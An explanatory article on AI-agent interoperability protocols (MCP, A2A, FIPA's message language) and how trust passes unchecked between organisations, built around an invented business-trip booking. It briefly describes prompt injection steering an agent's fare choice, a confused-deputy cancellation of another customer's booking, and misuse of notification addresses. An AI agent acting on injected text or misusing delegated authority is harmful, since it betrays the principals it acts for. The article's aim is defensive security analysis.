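# Interoperability standards for AI agents, and how trust passes unchecked between connected AI services

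## How AI services connect, and what it means for one to trust another

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a series of steps and then carries them out by calling other software. A customer-service agent, for example, might look up an order in a database, work out a refund and submit it to a payment system. Early agents mostly ran inside one organisation, on connections that its own engineers had written and could inspect. Agents now also send work to software that other organisations run, and those organisations' agents send work onward. Interoperability standards let them do this without new code for every pairing by specifying how programs find each other, format requests and return results.

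An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When an agent sends a request to a system that its principal does not control, that system's operator has to decide how much of the request to accept. Here, system A trusts system B to the extent that A's code acts on what B sends. Some trust is based on a contract, a login or a signature. Trust is implicit when a system has no such basis and acts on another's request, data or claim of identity without checking the authority behind it, often because no engineer noticed that there was something to check.

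### What MCP and A2A each standardise

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A tool server, which MCP calls a server, is a program such as a calendar, code repository or booking database that offers actions an agent can call or records it can read. The AI company Anthropic explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that MCP was needed because every new data source required its own custom connector. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty tools takes up to 200 connectors if engineers join each pair separately. With a common protocol, each of the thirty programs implements it once.

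Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, describe three parts of a connection. The host is the AI application, the client is the component inside it that talks to servers, and the server provides access to the tool. The client asks the server for a list of what it offers, and the server returns descriptions. The model picks a tool based on those descriptions, the client sends the call, and the server runs it and returns a result.

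The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a client agent, which formulates a task, and a remote agent, which works on it. The client agent finds a suitable remote agent by reading its Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills and how to reach it. Unlike a tool, a remote agent plans its own steps. It may take days to complete a task, send back questions, and call tools and agents that the client agent has no record of.

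A2A keeps an agent's inner workings private by design. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, call this "opaque execution". They say it appeals to firms that want to cooperate without exposing their prompts and tools, but makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder. MCP can also hide how a service works, because a server's operator can put another language model, or another company's service, behind what looks like a simple tool.

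Most real arrangements would use both protocols. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant manager's agent that needs ingredients urgently. It uses MCP to read the restaurant's own stock system and A2A to deal with the suppliers' agents, which quote prices and delivery.

### Who looks after the standards

Anthropic released MCP as open source on 25 November 2024. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took it over on 23 June 2025. IBM Research had launched a rival, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March 2025. That August, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that ACP would merge into A2A and that the ACP team would wind down active development. The initials still cause confusion because they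 also fit the Agent Client Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which are separate protocols, as Branscombe (2026) points out in *The protocol proliferation problem*.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF, 2025), a body the Linux Foundation set up specifically for agent software, as one of its three founding projects. A2A stayed in the Linux Foundation's general portfolio until 17 August 2026, when the Linux Foundation announced its transfer to the AAIF in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The AAIF now hosts both protocols, and what remains of IBM's ACP is part of A2A.

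The foundation counts more than 150 organisations that back A2A. For MCP, The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* (2026) reported over 110 million downloads a month in May 2026. Both numbers come from promotional material, and neither measures use very well, since a company can back a standard without running it and automated builds download the same package repeatedly. They do show that the large vendors have settled on these two standards.

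Common governance gives engineers one place to agree on message formats and versions, but it has not yet settled who is responsible for what an agent does. When the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced its 305th member in October 2026, its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, said the new members were still asking how agents authenticate, how anyone verifies their actions, and who is accountable when an agent acts on an organisation's behalf.

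### A trip that crosses three organisations

In an invented example, an engineer named Dana tells her manufacturing firm's assistant to get her to a customer meeting in Lisbon and home the next day, in economy class, for less than €600. The assistant sends the task over A2A to a travel agency's agent, which compares flights and then calls an airline's booking service, an MCP server. Each request from one system to the next is a hop, so booking Dana's trip takes two hops between organisations.

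The firm, the agency and the airline are also three trust domains, each a set of systems that one administration governs under its own policies. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) extends the term to cover organisations that have signed federation agreements with each other. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired on 16 September 2026, so it is not a standard. It is still useful for its account of a boundary between domains, across which nobody may assume that credentials and policy claims hold until someone has explicitly arranged it. It adds that two agents inside the same domain do not automatically trust each other either.

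The airline's server receives a request to book a seat for Dana, together with a credential. The server then makes two checks that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who sent the request, and here the credential belongs to the travel agency. Authorization determines whether that sender may do what it requests, and the agency's account allows bookings. A permission's scope is the set of actions and data it covers. The agency's scope probably includes searching, booking, changing and cancelling on behalf of all its customers.

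The credential is probably a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies it can pass as the agency. King and colleagues want agents to prove they hold a private key instead, for example by signing part of each request, so that a stolen credential is useless without the key.

Dana, meanwhile, has delegated. Delegation means giving another party some of your authority so that it can act for you. Dana's firm lets its assistant arrange travel within company policy, and the assistant passes part of that authority to the agency's agent. The airline receives no information about this delegation unless somebody builds a way to send it.

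The airline's operator would need to answer five questions to know the booking is sound. The table shows what a typical server could check in Dana's case and what it would accept without checking.

| Question | What the airline can check | What it takes on faith |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | The credential belongs to the agency's account | Nobody has copied the credential |
| For whom? | The request contains a passenger's name | Dana, or her firm, wanted this trip |
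| With what permission? | The agency's account may book seats | The firm approved this flight at this price |
| Where did the content come from? | The message arrived unaltered from the agency's system | The dates and the choice of flight go back to Dana's instructions |
| What do the words mean? | Each field holds a value of the right type | The agency's agent and the airline use a term such as "flexible fare" in the same sense |

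A good answer to the question in one row does not answer the others. If the airline requires the strongest proof of possession available, it can be certain that the caller is the agency's agent. But the agent may still be booking a trip that nobody requested, because a fault made it run an old task twice. If the airline then phones Dana and she confirms that she wants to fly, it knows whom the agent is acting for, but the seat may be in business class, which her firm never permitted.

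An agent can stay within its permissions while acting on content from a bad source. Dana's firm allows any economy flight under €600, and the agency's agent picks one at €590 because a web page it read while comparing fares contained text steering it there. Text in data that a language model treats as an instruction is called prompt injection, and here it works without breaking the firm's rules on price or class.

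Two connected services can use the same word for different things, even when everything else in the exchange works. Dana's assistant requests a "flexible" ticket, which at her firm means one that it can cancel for a refund. The airline's "flexible" tickets can be moved to another date but not refunded. Both systems accept the word and the field passes validation, so the firm discovers the difference only when the customer calls off the meeting.

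MCP's tool descriptions do not close these gaps. On permission, Xiong and colleagues point out that a description can give an agent everything it needs to invoke a tool without making the call authorized, safe in context or consistent with the organisation's policy. They conclude that the application hosting the agent has to check these things at run time. Such checks help Dana's firm with its own assistant, but they do much less for the airline, which cannot see the agency's host application and has to take the agency's word that the checks took place.

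### The confused deputy

One of these failures was known in computer security as the confused deputy long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the language, so they gave it permission to write to files in SYSX, the system directory that held the statistics file.

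The company's billing records were in SYSX as well. A user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found that it could write in SYSX, and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

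Every check in the story worked. The user, who had no right to touch the billing file, never did, and the compiler that wrote to it had the right to do so. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate power and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. Teaching slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, attribute the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user's rights and its own. The compiler should have opened the debugging file with the user's rights, but the operating system could not tell which rights were intended. GNU's short entry *confused deputy* traces the problem to the separation of designation from authorization. The file name came from the user and the permission from the compiler, with nothing to tie the two together.

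Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for a debugging file instead of just the file's name. The user had no capability for the billing file and therefore could not have passed one to the compiler.

The travel agency's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its single account with the airline can change any booking the agency has ever made. Suppose the assistant at Dana's firm, by mistake or because someone has tampered with it, sends the agent the reference number of another customer's booking and asks it to cancel. The agent passes the reference to the airline with its own credential. The airline authenticates the agency, confirms that it is allowed to cancel bookings, and cancels the other customer's flight. Like the billing file's name, the booking reference only identified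 what to change, and the authority to change it came from the agency's credential.

The modern version is harder to contain because an agent's next step depends on how a model interprets all the text it receives, including text that outsiders wrote. No one can list in advance every input that might redirect the agent. Tymshare's compiler was ordinary code that always treated the file name as a file name, so its staff could have found the fault by reading the program and fixed it with one extra test.

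### Why sound pairs can make an unsound chain

The agency can prevent that mistake by checking that each reference belongs to the customer who sent the task. A broader weakness would remain even if all three organisations had been careful about their partners. Dana's firm reviewed the agency's security before signing a contract, and the agency did the same with the airline. Both judgements may have been right, but no one has assessed whether the firm and the airline should trust each other, even though each now depends on the other.

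The services depend on each other in both directions. The airline's server returns a fare and its conditions, the agency's agent condenses them into a recommendation, and Dana's assistant moves a meeting and books a hotel to fit. An error in the airline's reply would then reach the firm's calendar and accounts. The firm's security staff may not know which airline systems the agency's agent queries, because A2A does not require a remote agent to disclose its tools. In the other direction, the airline accepts bookings from the agency, the agency accepts tasks from Dana's assistant, and the assistant reads Dana's email, so anyone who can email Dana has some chance of influencing what the airline receives.

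One problem is that errors accumulate. If each judgement about a partner is right 98 times in 100, and the errors are independent, then five in a row are all right about 90 times in 100 (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). A more serious problem is that people make each judgement for a particular purpose. The agency relies on the airline's data because a wrong fare costs it little and the airline will correct it. Dana's firm uses the same data to decide whether an engineer will be at a contract signing. The agency never weighed the risk of the engineer missing the signing, because it had no reason to.

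Evidence is also lost along the way. At the first hop, the agency could check the assistant's credential and see the task the firm sent. At the second hop, the agency's agent presents its own credential to the airline, and the record of what the firm asked for stays on the agency's system. The airline would have nothing to check Dana's €600 limit against, however strict its login.

Forwarding the firm's credential with the request is unsafe if that credential is a bearer token, because the airline could then use it to access the firm's account at the agency. King and colleagues propose instead that a gateway at the boundary between two domains exchange the caller's token for a new one that works only in the destination domain and grants only the permissions the task needs. A further token carries the context of the task from step to step. Their draft also requires credentials to identify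 the agent and the principal separately, so that a server can enforce a rule such as "this agent, acting for this user, may book this seat."

Under that scheme the airline could in principle see that the agency's agent was acting for Dana's firm, and within what limits. But it could rely on the firm's signed statement only if it already had reason to accept the firm's signature, or that of an authority vouching for the firm. An airline that sells through agencies will usually never have dealt with the firm.

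## FIPA's message standard and the problem of shared meaning

Researchers worked on the "flexible ticket" problem long before MCP and A2A. In the 1990s they designed languages in which software agents could exchange messages, and tried to standardise the meaning of each message as well as its format. An early one was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which its designers built for agents that each resembled a store of facts, according to *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025). Its successor came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a nonprofit association in Geneva that had 56 members in 2002.

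Both languages drew on speech act theory, the philosophical view that saying something is also doing something, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Each message therefore names an act. FIPA (2002) defined 22 of them, including inform, request, propose, agree and refuse. Developers had to support only one, but an agent that used an act had to use it as FIPA defined it.

### What "inform" meant

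With "inform", one agent tells another that a claim is true. For a sender i, a receiver j and a claim φ, FIPA defined a precondition, which has to hold before the sender may perform the act, and an intended effect:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

B stands for "believes", so Bᵢφ means that the sender believes the claim. Bifⱼφ means that the receiver believes either the claim or its opposite. Uifⱼφ means that the receiver is unsure but leans one way. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". In plain words, the sender believes the claim and does not think the receiver already has a view on it, and the message is meant to make the receiver believe it.

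The sender must not tell the receiver something it thinks the receiver already has a view on, but it does not have to find out what the receiver knows. Read strictly, this precondition rules out an ordinary reminder. An airline's agent would violate it by repeating a departure time that it knows the travel agency's agent already has.

The first half of the precondition assumes that the sender is sincere, as FIPA's commentary states outright. A further rule lets anyone who observes an act conclude that its lasting preconditions held. If the airline's agent informs the agency's agent that seat 14C is free, the agency's agent may conclude that the airline's agent believes it. FIPA left the question of whether the seat really is free to the receiver's trust in the sender's "sincerity and reliability". But the receiver has already relied on the sender's sincerity in concluding what the sender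 believes. A lying agent would send the same characters. By FIPA's definition it would not have performed an inform, but the receiver would have no way to know.

FIPA considered messages that pass through an intermediary. Suppose Dana's assistant asks the agency's agent to tell the airline that Dana holds a valid passport. In what FIPA called strong proxying, the agency's agent must itself believe the claim before passing it on. In weak proxying, it tells the airline only that the assistant wants the claim conveyed. The airline can tell whether the agency's agent is vouching for the claim or only relaying it, as long as the agent is honest about this.

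### Private beliefs or public commitments

In 1998 Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected that nobody outside an agent can observe what it believes. Suppose seat 14C turns out to be taken. The airline's agent broke the standard if it lied, but complied if its record was out of date. The agency receives the same message in both cases, so it cannot tell whether the airline followed the standard.

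Singh proposed instead to define messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment binds one party to bring something about for another if a stated condition holds. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis, Singh and colleagues (2013) give the example of an offer, which commits a merchant to deliver goods if the customer pays. If the airline quotes €590 until 6 p.m., the agency pays at 5 p.m. and the airline then refuses the seat, anyone with a copy of the messages can see that the airline broke its commitment, without knowing what its agent believed. However, messages can cross in transit and leave the customer thinking that a commitment exists when the merchant thinks it does not.

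Defenders of beliefs and intentions argued that these made agents flexible. FIPA's language grew out of an earlier one called ARCOL. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which submitted ARCOL, promised that developers could add a new service without specifying how it related to all the others, because the agents would reason about each other's messages. Frank Dignum, one of the nine, similarly argues that an agent that knows what shared message types mean can choose a suitable message without knowing the exact sequence the other side follows.

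Dignum also doubts that commitments solve Singh's problem. He thinks they move it elsewhere, because an agent's commitments do not determine what it will do, and some institution has to make it keep them. Amit Chopra answers that commitments are meant for judging behaviour, not predicting it. Another of the nine, Jamal Bentahar, accepts public definitions but thinks beliefs and intentions still matter when an agent decides what to say. He adds that an agent can fulfil a commitment by unauthorised means, so keeping its commitments does not prove that it behaved well.

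For agents that belong to different organisations, Singh's side has the better argument. Dignum is right that somebody has to enforce commitments, but firms already have contracts and courts for that, and these rely on records of what the parties said and did. The nine researchers disagreed about much else, but all accepted that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems, where no one can inspect another party's agents.

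### Why the standard faded

In about 2001 and 2002, FIPA invited alternatives that did not depend on agents' mental states. Andrew Jones, another of the nine, presented one, but FIPA did not follow it up and later made the belief-based version its standard.

Developers mostly used FIPA's message types without their formal definitions. JADE, a Java framework for building agents, left the definitions out, which Chopra and colleagues put down to the difficulty of implementing them. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an attempt to add them. At its most basic level, the add-on checked that messages were consistent, for example by stopping an inform message whose content was an action instead of a claim. It could not check whether another organisation's agent believed the claims it sent. Singh's commitment-based approach fared little better in practice, since Chopra and colleagues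 conceded that it also lacked development tools.

The definition of "inform" also did not specify what the claim itself meant. FIPA's annex notes that a message needs parameters identifying its content language and its ontology (a formal vocabulary of terms and the relations between them), unless the agents settle these some other way. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) traces the standard's failure to this part of the design. The formal languages were cumbersome, and the ontology parameter was only a label, with no mechanism for reconciling different vocabularies. An agent that did not recognise the label could reply "not-understood", the one act every agent had to support, which told the sender that nothing had been done. But if both agents recognised the label and interpreted one of its terms differently, neither received a warning.

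Singh came to think that a general-purpose agent language was the wrong goal. For example, on a stock market a "price quote" means the price of the last trade, in a shop it means a firm offer, and at an auction it means the bid to beat. He suggested that each community of users define its own terms, and that the wider standard cover only how communities add to and refine those definitions.

### Free text in the current protocols

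Unlike FIPA's language, MCP and A2A standardise the format of an exchange and leave most of its meaning to ordinary language. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), which compares them with FIPA's language, places that meaning in MCP's tool descriptions and in the skills listed on A2A's Agent Cards. A language model interprets these texts, and nobody can verify from the text alone that a tool works as described. *A Layered Protocol Architecture* gives the example of a travel agent's message to a booking agent. The message has separate fields for the protocol, sender and receiver, but the request is a sentence, and the protocol provides no guaranteed way to settle what it means.

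Dana's firm can start using a new travel agency without anyone writing an ontology, because a model can read the agency's description of its skills in English. This approach is close to what the ARCOL proposal promised, and it needs none of FIPA's logic. But a remote agent that could ask what "flexible" means will do so only if its model detects the ambiguity. Otherwise the agent acts on one reading, and the sender has no sign that there was another.

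*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) treats shared syntax and shared meaning as separate tasks and argues that protocols should support both, including by checking that an action preserves what the sender intended. *G2CP* (2026) proposes a stricter remedy, in which all agents refer to entities in a single shared graph that domain experts have helped validate. That could work where one operator runs all the agents. Dana's firm, the agency and the airline have no such graph, and they would first have to agree on who should maintain one.

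### What the protocols cannot express

Kang and Diponegoro's *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) covers group decisions rather than the meaning of words. Its findings are still relevant to shared meaning, because a word such as "approved" often refers to a decision involving several people or agents.

The researchers listed six things a protocol would need to define for agents to make decisions together under rules, drawing on organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and governance standards such as the EU AI Act. They then read the specifications of five protocols as of June 2026. These were MCP, A2A, IBM's ACP, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft proposal for registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The researchers marked each item as supported, partial or absent in each protocol, counting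 only what the specification defines and not what developers could build on top of it.

To show what was missing, they wrote out the messages five agents would need to decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. The table pairs these messages with the protocols that received partial credit.

| Concept | Example message | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Admit the security reviewer to this decision, in the role of sceptic | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
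| Deliberation | Challenge a claim and demand evidence for it | ACP |
| Voting | Cast a vote that stays sealed until all have voted | None |
| Dissent | Keep the reviewer's objection in the record of the decision | None |
| Human escalation | Send the decision to a named executive if average confidence falls below 0.6 | None |
| Audit | Log a signed event linked to the one before it | MCP, ERC-8004 |

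No protocol fully supported any of the six, and of the 30 ratings, 24 were for no support and 6 for partial support. ACP and ERC-8004 did best, with two partial ratings each, and ANP had none. Kang and Diponegoro credit only ACP with typed negotiating moves in FIPA's style, such as propose, accept, reject and counter, but ACP had merged into A2A ten months before their analysis.

Any of these protocols can carry a vote or an objection as text. But Kang and Diponegoro argue that the protocols cannot interpret, check or enforce these messages, so every application has to invent its own rules for doing so. They think A2A could add these functions through its extension mechanism, though they found that nobody had yet proposed such an extension. MCP would be harder to adapt because its sessions connect a client to a tool server and do not keep the lasting shared state that a group decision needs.

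Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge four limits. The specifications change quickly, and "partial" is a matter of judgement. Their six concepts come from Western organisational theory, so another tradition might produce a different list. A company can also build a sound decision process on a protocol that defines none of them. Some of the marks are open to argument. MCP lets a server ask a person for input mid-task, but Kang and Diponegoro do not count this as even partial support for human escalation. They give MCP partial credit for audit because its tool calls return structured responses, but give A2A none for an extension that lets operators link records across systems. Changing MCP's escalation mark and A2A's audit mark to partial would give each protocol two partial marks, but no protocol would fully support any of the six concepts.

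### Two meanings of "approved"

At Dana's firm, "approved" means that her manager agrees a trip is necessary. The finance department checks the fare later, before anyone pays. At the travel agency, "approved" means that the client has accepted the itinerary and the agency may issue the ticket. Dana's assistant tells the agency's agent over A2A that the Lisbon trip is approved, in economy, for less than €600. The agency's agent finds a non-refundable seat at €590, issues the ticket, charges the firm's account and replies that the approved trip is booked. Finance would have rejected a non-refundable fare because the customer had not yet confirmed the meeting, but it learns of the purchase from the invoice.

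Both messages are valid because they have the right format and come from authenticated senders, the agency's account allows it to issue tickets, and each message is true in its sender's sense of the word. FIPA's conditions for "inform" also hold, because the assistant believed that the trip was approved, had no reason to think the agency's agent already had a view, and wanted that agent to believe the claim. The formula represents the claim with one symbol, φ, which the two organisations interpret as different claims.

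FIPA's other acts would have been more useful here. None of the 22 is called "approve", but "accept-proposal" tells the receiver that the sender intends it to carry out a particular action the receiver has proposed, under stated conditions. If the agency's agent had proposed the €590 seat and waited for an "accept-proposal" message, neither side would have needed the word "approved". The firm would still have had to prevent its assistant from accepting before finance had looked at the fare.

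Companies that connect their agents have started to hear this advice. In *Your agents are leaving the building*, Grannis (2026) collected recommendations from colleagues at Google Cloud. One of them, John Abel, tells organisations to agree on terms and data formats with their partners. He warns that "things break fast" when two companies' agents define the same terms differently. Dana's case suggests that such failures can also take time to notice, since every system involved records a successful booking.

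A more reliable message would replace "approved" with separate fields for who decided, what they agreed to, the highest price, whether the agency may spend money, and when the permission expires. The two organisations would have to agree on those fields before their agents exchanged messages. The same work made FIPA's ontologies cumbersome, but here it covers a handful of terms instead of a whole field of business. Payment mandates, signed records of what a buyer has authorised an agent to purchase, provide a shared vocabulary of this narrower kind.

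## Agent Cards and tasks in the A2A protocol

A2A also gives the firm and the agency some shared terms, but these cover how agents hand over work, and the work itself is described in free text. Version 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026, has four main objects (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), and Dana's booking uses all of them. They are the Agent Card; the task, a unit of work; the message, which the two agents send each other about the task; and the artifact, which the task produces.

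### Finding and reading the card

Dana's assistant takes the agency's domain name, adds the path /.well-known/agent-card.json, where an A2A agent normally publishes its card, and downloads the file. The download should need no login, because a new client needs the card to find out how to log in. The assistant could also get the card from a catalogue of agents, or the firm's engineers could store a copy in advance.

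The table shows a shortened card for the agency's agent. The agency is invented, but the field names come from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| name | Business Trip Agent |
| description | Books flights and hotels for corporate customers |
| provider | The agency's name and website |
| supportedInterfaces | The web address for requests, the message format and the protocol version, 1.0 |
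| securitySchemes | OAuth 2.0, with the address of the agency's login server |
| skills | "Book flight": finds and books flights within a customer's travel policy. Example request: "Book an economy return to Lisbon" |
| signatures | One digital signature |

Ordinary software can read the address and the login method, but the specification describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept". So the assistant's model has to judge whether "book flight" suits Dana's trip, unless the firm's engineers have already chosen the agency.

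The agency can also serve a longer card to logged-in callers, which may list extra skills or give different details to different customers. A client that fetches this extended card should use it in place of the public one for the rest of its session. The firm's security staff may therefore have reviewed a different card from the one the assistant is using.

### Logging in and handing over the work

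A card can offer five kinds of login: an API key, a standard web login such as a bearer token, OAuth 2.0 (in which a login server issues access tokens), OpenID Connect (which adds identity information to OAuth), and mutual TLS (in which both sides present certificates). The card names the method, but the firm has to obtain the credential separately. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* explains that between organisations this usually means registering the client at the partner's login server, then exchanging and maintaining a secret, once for every partner and every agent. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity services for agents, has an interest in the problem, but any firm with several partners would recognise it.

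The assistant then sends its message over an encrypted connection, with the credential attached. The message contains a unique identifier, the text of the request and a role. The role is "user" for everything the client sends, whether a person or a program wrote it, so it doesn't show that Dana asked for anything. The standard message also has no field for the principal, because A2A relies on the login to establish identity. Unless the credential identifies Dana, the agency learns about her only from the text.

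The message also lacks a field for the skill. The agency can state on its card that booking needs a broader permission than searching, but when a request arrives, its server has no skill name to compare with the caller's permissions. The agent has to work out the skill from the text. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The agency would use the declaration only to narrow the caller's existing permissions, since otherwise a caller could gain a permission by declaring it. AGNTCY offers this as an illustration, and nobody has registered such an extension.

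The agency's server can answer a simple question directly. For a booking it creates a task, gives it an identifier and returns it. The task starts as "submitted", moves to "working" and ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected", after which it accepts no further messages. It can also pause in two states while the agent waits for input or for authorization. In the specification's own example of the first, a client asks an agent to book a flight and the agent asks where from and where to. The agency's agent could use the same pause to ask what Dana's firm means by "flexible". (A ninth value, "unspecified", covers a task whose state is unknown.)

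The assistant can follow the task by asking for its status at intervals, by keeping a connection open for live updates, or by registering an address for notifications. With notifications, the agency's server calls the firm's server, so the firm must check the credential on every notification and confirm that the notification is about a task the firm created. The agency should refuse to send notifications to private network addresses, because a client could register one to reach machines inside the agency's network.

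When the task completes, the agency's agent returns an artifact, in this case an itinerary and a ticket. The agency itself reports the task as "completed", and the protocol does not check that the airline holds a seat. The messages are a weak record of what the two sides agreed, because the agency decides which ones to keep in the task's history, and clients must not rely on finding them there unless the two sides have arranged it separately. A firm that expects a dispute over a word such as "approved" should keep its own copy of the messages.

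Repeated messages are also a risk. The agency's agent may use a message's identifier to recognise a duplicate, but the specification does not require it to. If the assistant loses its connection and resends the request, an agency that does not check for duplicates could buy two seats.

### What a signed card proves

The assistant fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the agency, then sends Dana's details to whatever address the card lists. A2A therefore lets the publisher sign the card. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and checking as separate options. An agency may publish unsigned cards, and a client may ignore signatures, although the specification recommends verifying at least one before trusting a card.

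A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The check fails if even one character has changed, which is awkward for a card, because two programs can write the same data with different spacing or with the fields in a different order. The publisher therefore first puts the card into a canonical form:

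1. It removes the signatures field and certain fields that hold only default values.
2. It sorts the remaining fields by name, writes numbers and text in one agreed way and strips unnecessary spaces, following a standard called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.
3. It signs the result in the JSON Web Signature format and attaches the signature to the card, with an identifier for the key and, optionally, an address from which to download the public key.

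The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received and checks the signature with the public key. If someone has changed the agency's web address, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this text. The holder may still be dishonest, or its agent may be unable to book a flight. The signature also does not authorize either side to do anything. The firm still has to decide whether to send the agency work, and the agency has to decide whether to accept it.

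The signature also does not prove that the key belongs to the agency. The client may download the public key from the address attached to the signature, but the card's publisher chose that address. An impostor can sign a false card with its own key, publish the matching public key and pass the check. The specification describes signatures as showing that a card comes from the claimed provider, but this is true only if the client has an independent reason to link the key with that provider.

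The client's operator has to supply that link. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from a network gateway vendor, lists the decisions involved: which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card. Dana's firm could keep its own store of trusted keys or pay an identity service to maintain one. AGNTCY runs such a service, which places an agent's card inside a signed credential. AGNTCY acknowledges that verifying the credential establishes only where the card came from, so the firm would still have to decide whether to trust the issuer.

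Signing the card helps most when the assistant gets it from a catalogue or a stored copy. If the assistant downloads the card directly from the agency's domain over an encrypted connection, it already has evidence that the agency's web server sent the file. The signature then mainly protects against someone who can alter files on that server but does not have the signing key.

An Agent Card has a version number but no expiry date, so an old card passes the signature check for as long as its key remains valid. If the agency has given up the web address in that card and a stranger has taken it over, a client with the old copy will accept the signature and send its requests to the stranger. Clients must not use expired or revoked keys, but the signing rules do not specify how a client finds out that a publisher has revoked one.

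### Checking each request against the caller

Under section 13.1 of the specification, the agency's main duty is to ensure that its server checks authorization on every operation and limits the result to what the caller may access. If another of the agency's customers obtains the identifier of Dana's task, that customer must not be able to read the task, cancel it, or register for notifications about it. A request to list tasks must return only the customer's own. The server must check authorization before it runs any database query that could reveal whether the task exists. It should also give the same answer for a task that does not exist and one that the caller may not see, since a difference would let callers discover real identifiers by guessing.

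This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem, because knowing a task's identifier is no longer enough to act on the task. It does not cover the earlier example of another customer's booking reference. That reference is part of the message's text, not an A2A task, so the agency's own code still has to check it.

Section 13.1 also lets each agency decide what a caller is allowed to do. One agency might let only Dana's assistant see her itinerary, while another might let any agent from her firm read or cancel it. Both would comply, and the card has no standard field where an agency can state which rule it uses.

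### When an agent needs more permission

An agent may find partway through a task that it lacks the authority to continue. Suppose the only seat that gets Dana to Lisbon in time costs €640, which is above her limit. The agency's agent moves the task to TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and attaches a message explaining what it needs. An agent can use the same state to ask for an access token or a person's consent to a destructive action.

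The assistant can refuse, negotiate, or ask Dana's manager. If it is working on a task for another A2A agent, such as one that plans the whole customer visit, it can move that task to the same state and pass the request up. Each agent in a longer chain can do the same until the request reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY points out that this person then knows both the goal they originally set and the specific action an agent several steps away wants to take.

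The specification uses "credential" for whatever represents the approval. By default, the agent that asked for approval must arrange to receive the credential outside the A2A exchange, preferably over a secure channel. If the credential went down the chain in ordinary messages, every agent in the chain could copy it. Organisations that still want to send it that way should tie it to the requesting agent, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypt any sensitive content. An agent that receives a credential directly may resume at once, so the assistant may not learn that work has restarted unless it is following the task.

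A2A does not define what the approval covers. Version 1.0 leaves the logic to each implementer. A newer section of the working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, states that the protocol does not set the permission's scope, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. The implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension has to define these. The draft also states that an agent must not treat the paused state as permission, or assume that a credential covers later messages on the same task.

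If Dana's manager approves €640, the agency's agent might take this as consent to that one seat or to any seat at that price. The fare may rise to €655 while the agent is paying, or the manager may change her mind ten minutes later. If the agency and the firm have not settled these points in advance, they will again mean different things by "approved", even though both have followed the protocol correctly.

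AGNTCY calls the omission deliberate. The closest thing to a reason in the specification is its general approach to security, which treats agents as ordinary business applications and relies on established web practice. Each agent can base its rules on users, roles, projects or organisations. This makes some sense because a bank and a travel agency need different rules and already have systems that enforce them. The drawback is that any A2A client can receive a request for permission, but none can tell from the protocol alone what it would grant by agreeing.

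Others have begun to fill the gap. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* presents an extension that lets an agent request digitally signed credentials during a task. AGNTCY outlines a short-lived permission limited to one task, one agent and named actions, but its identity service does not issue such permissions yet. The outline also shows that, whatever the format, a server can check whether a request to buy a seat matches an approved action, but not whether the purchase serves Dana's goal, because that goal is written in ordinary prose.

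### What the client cannot see

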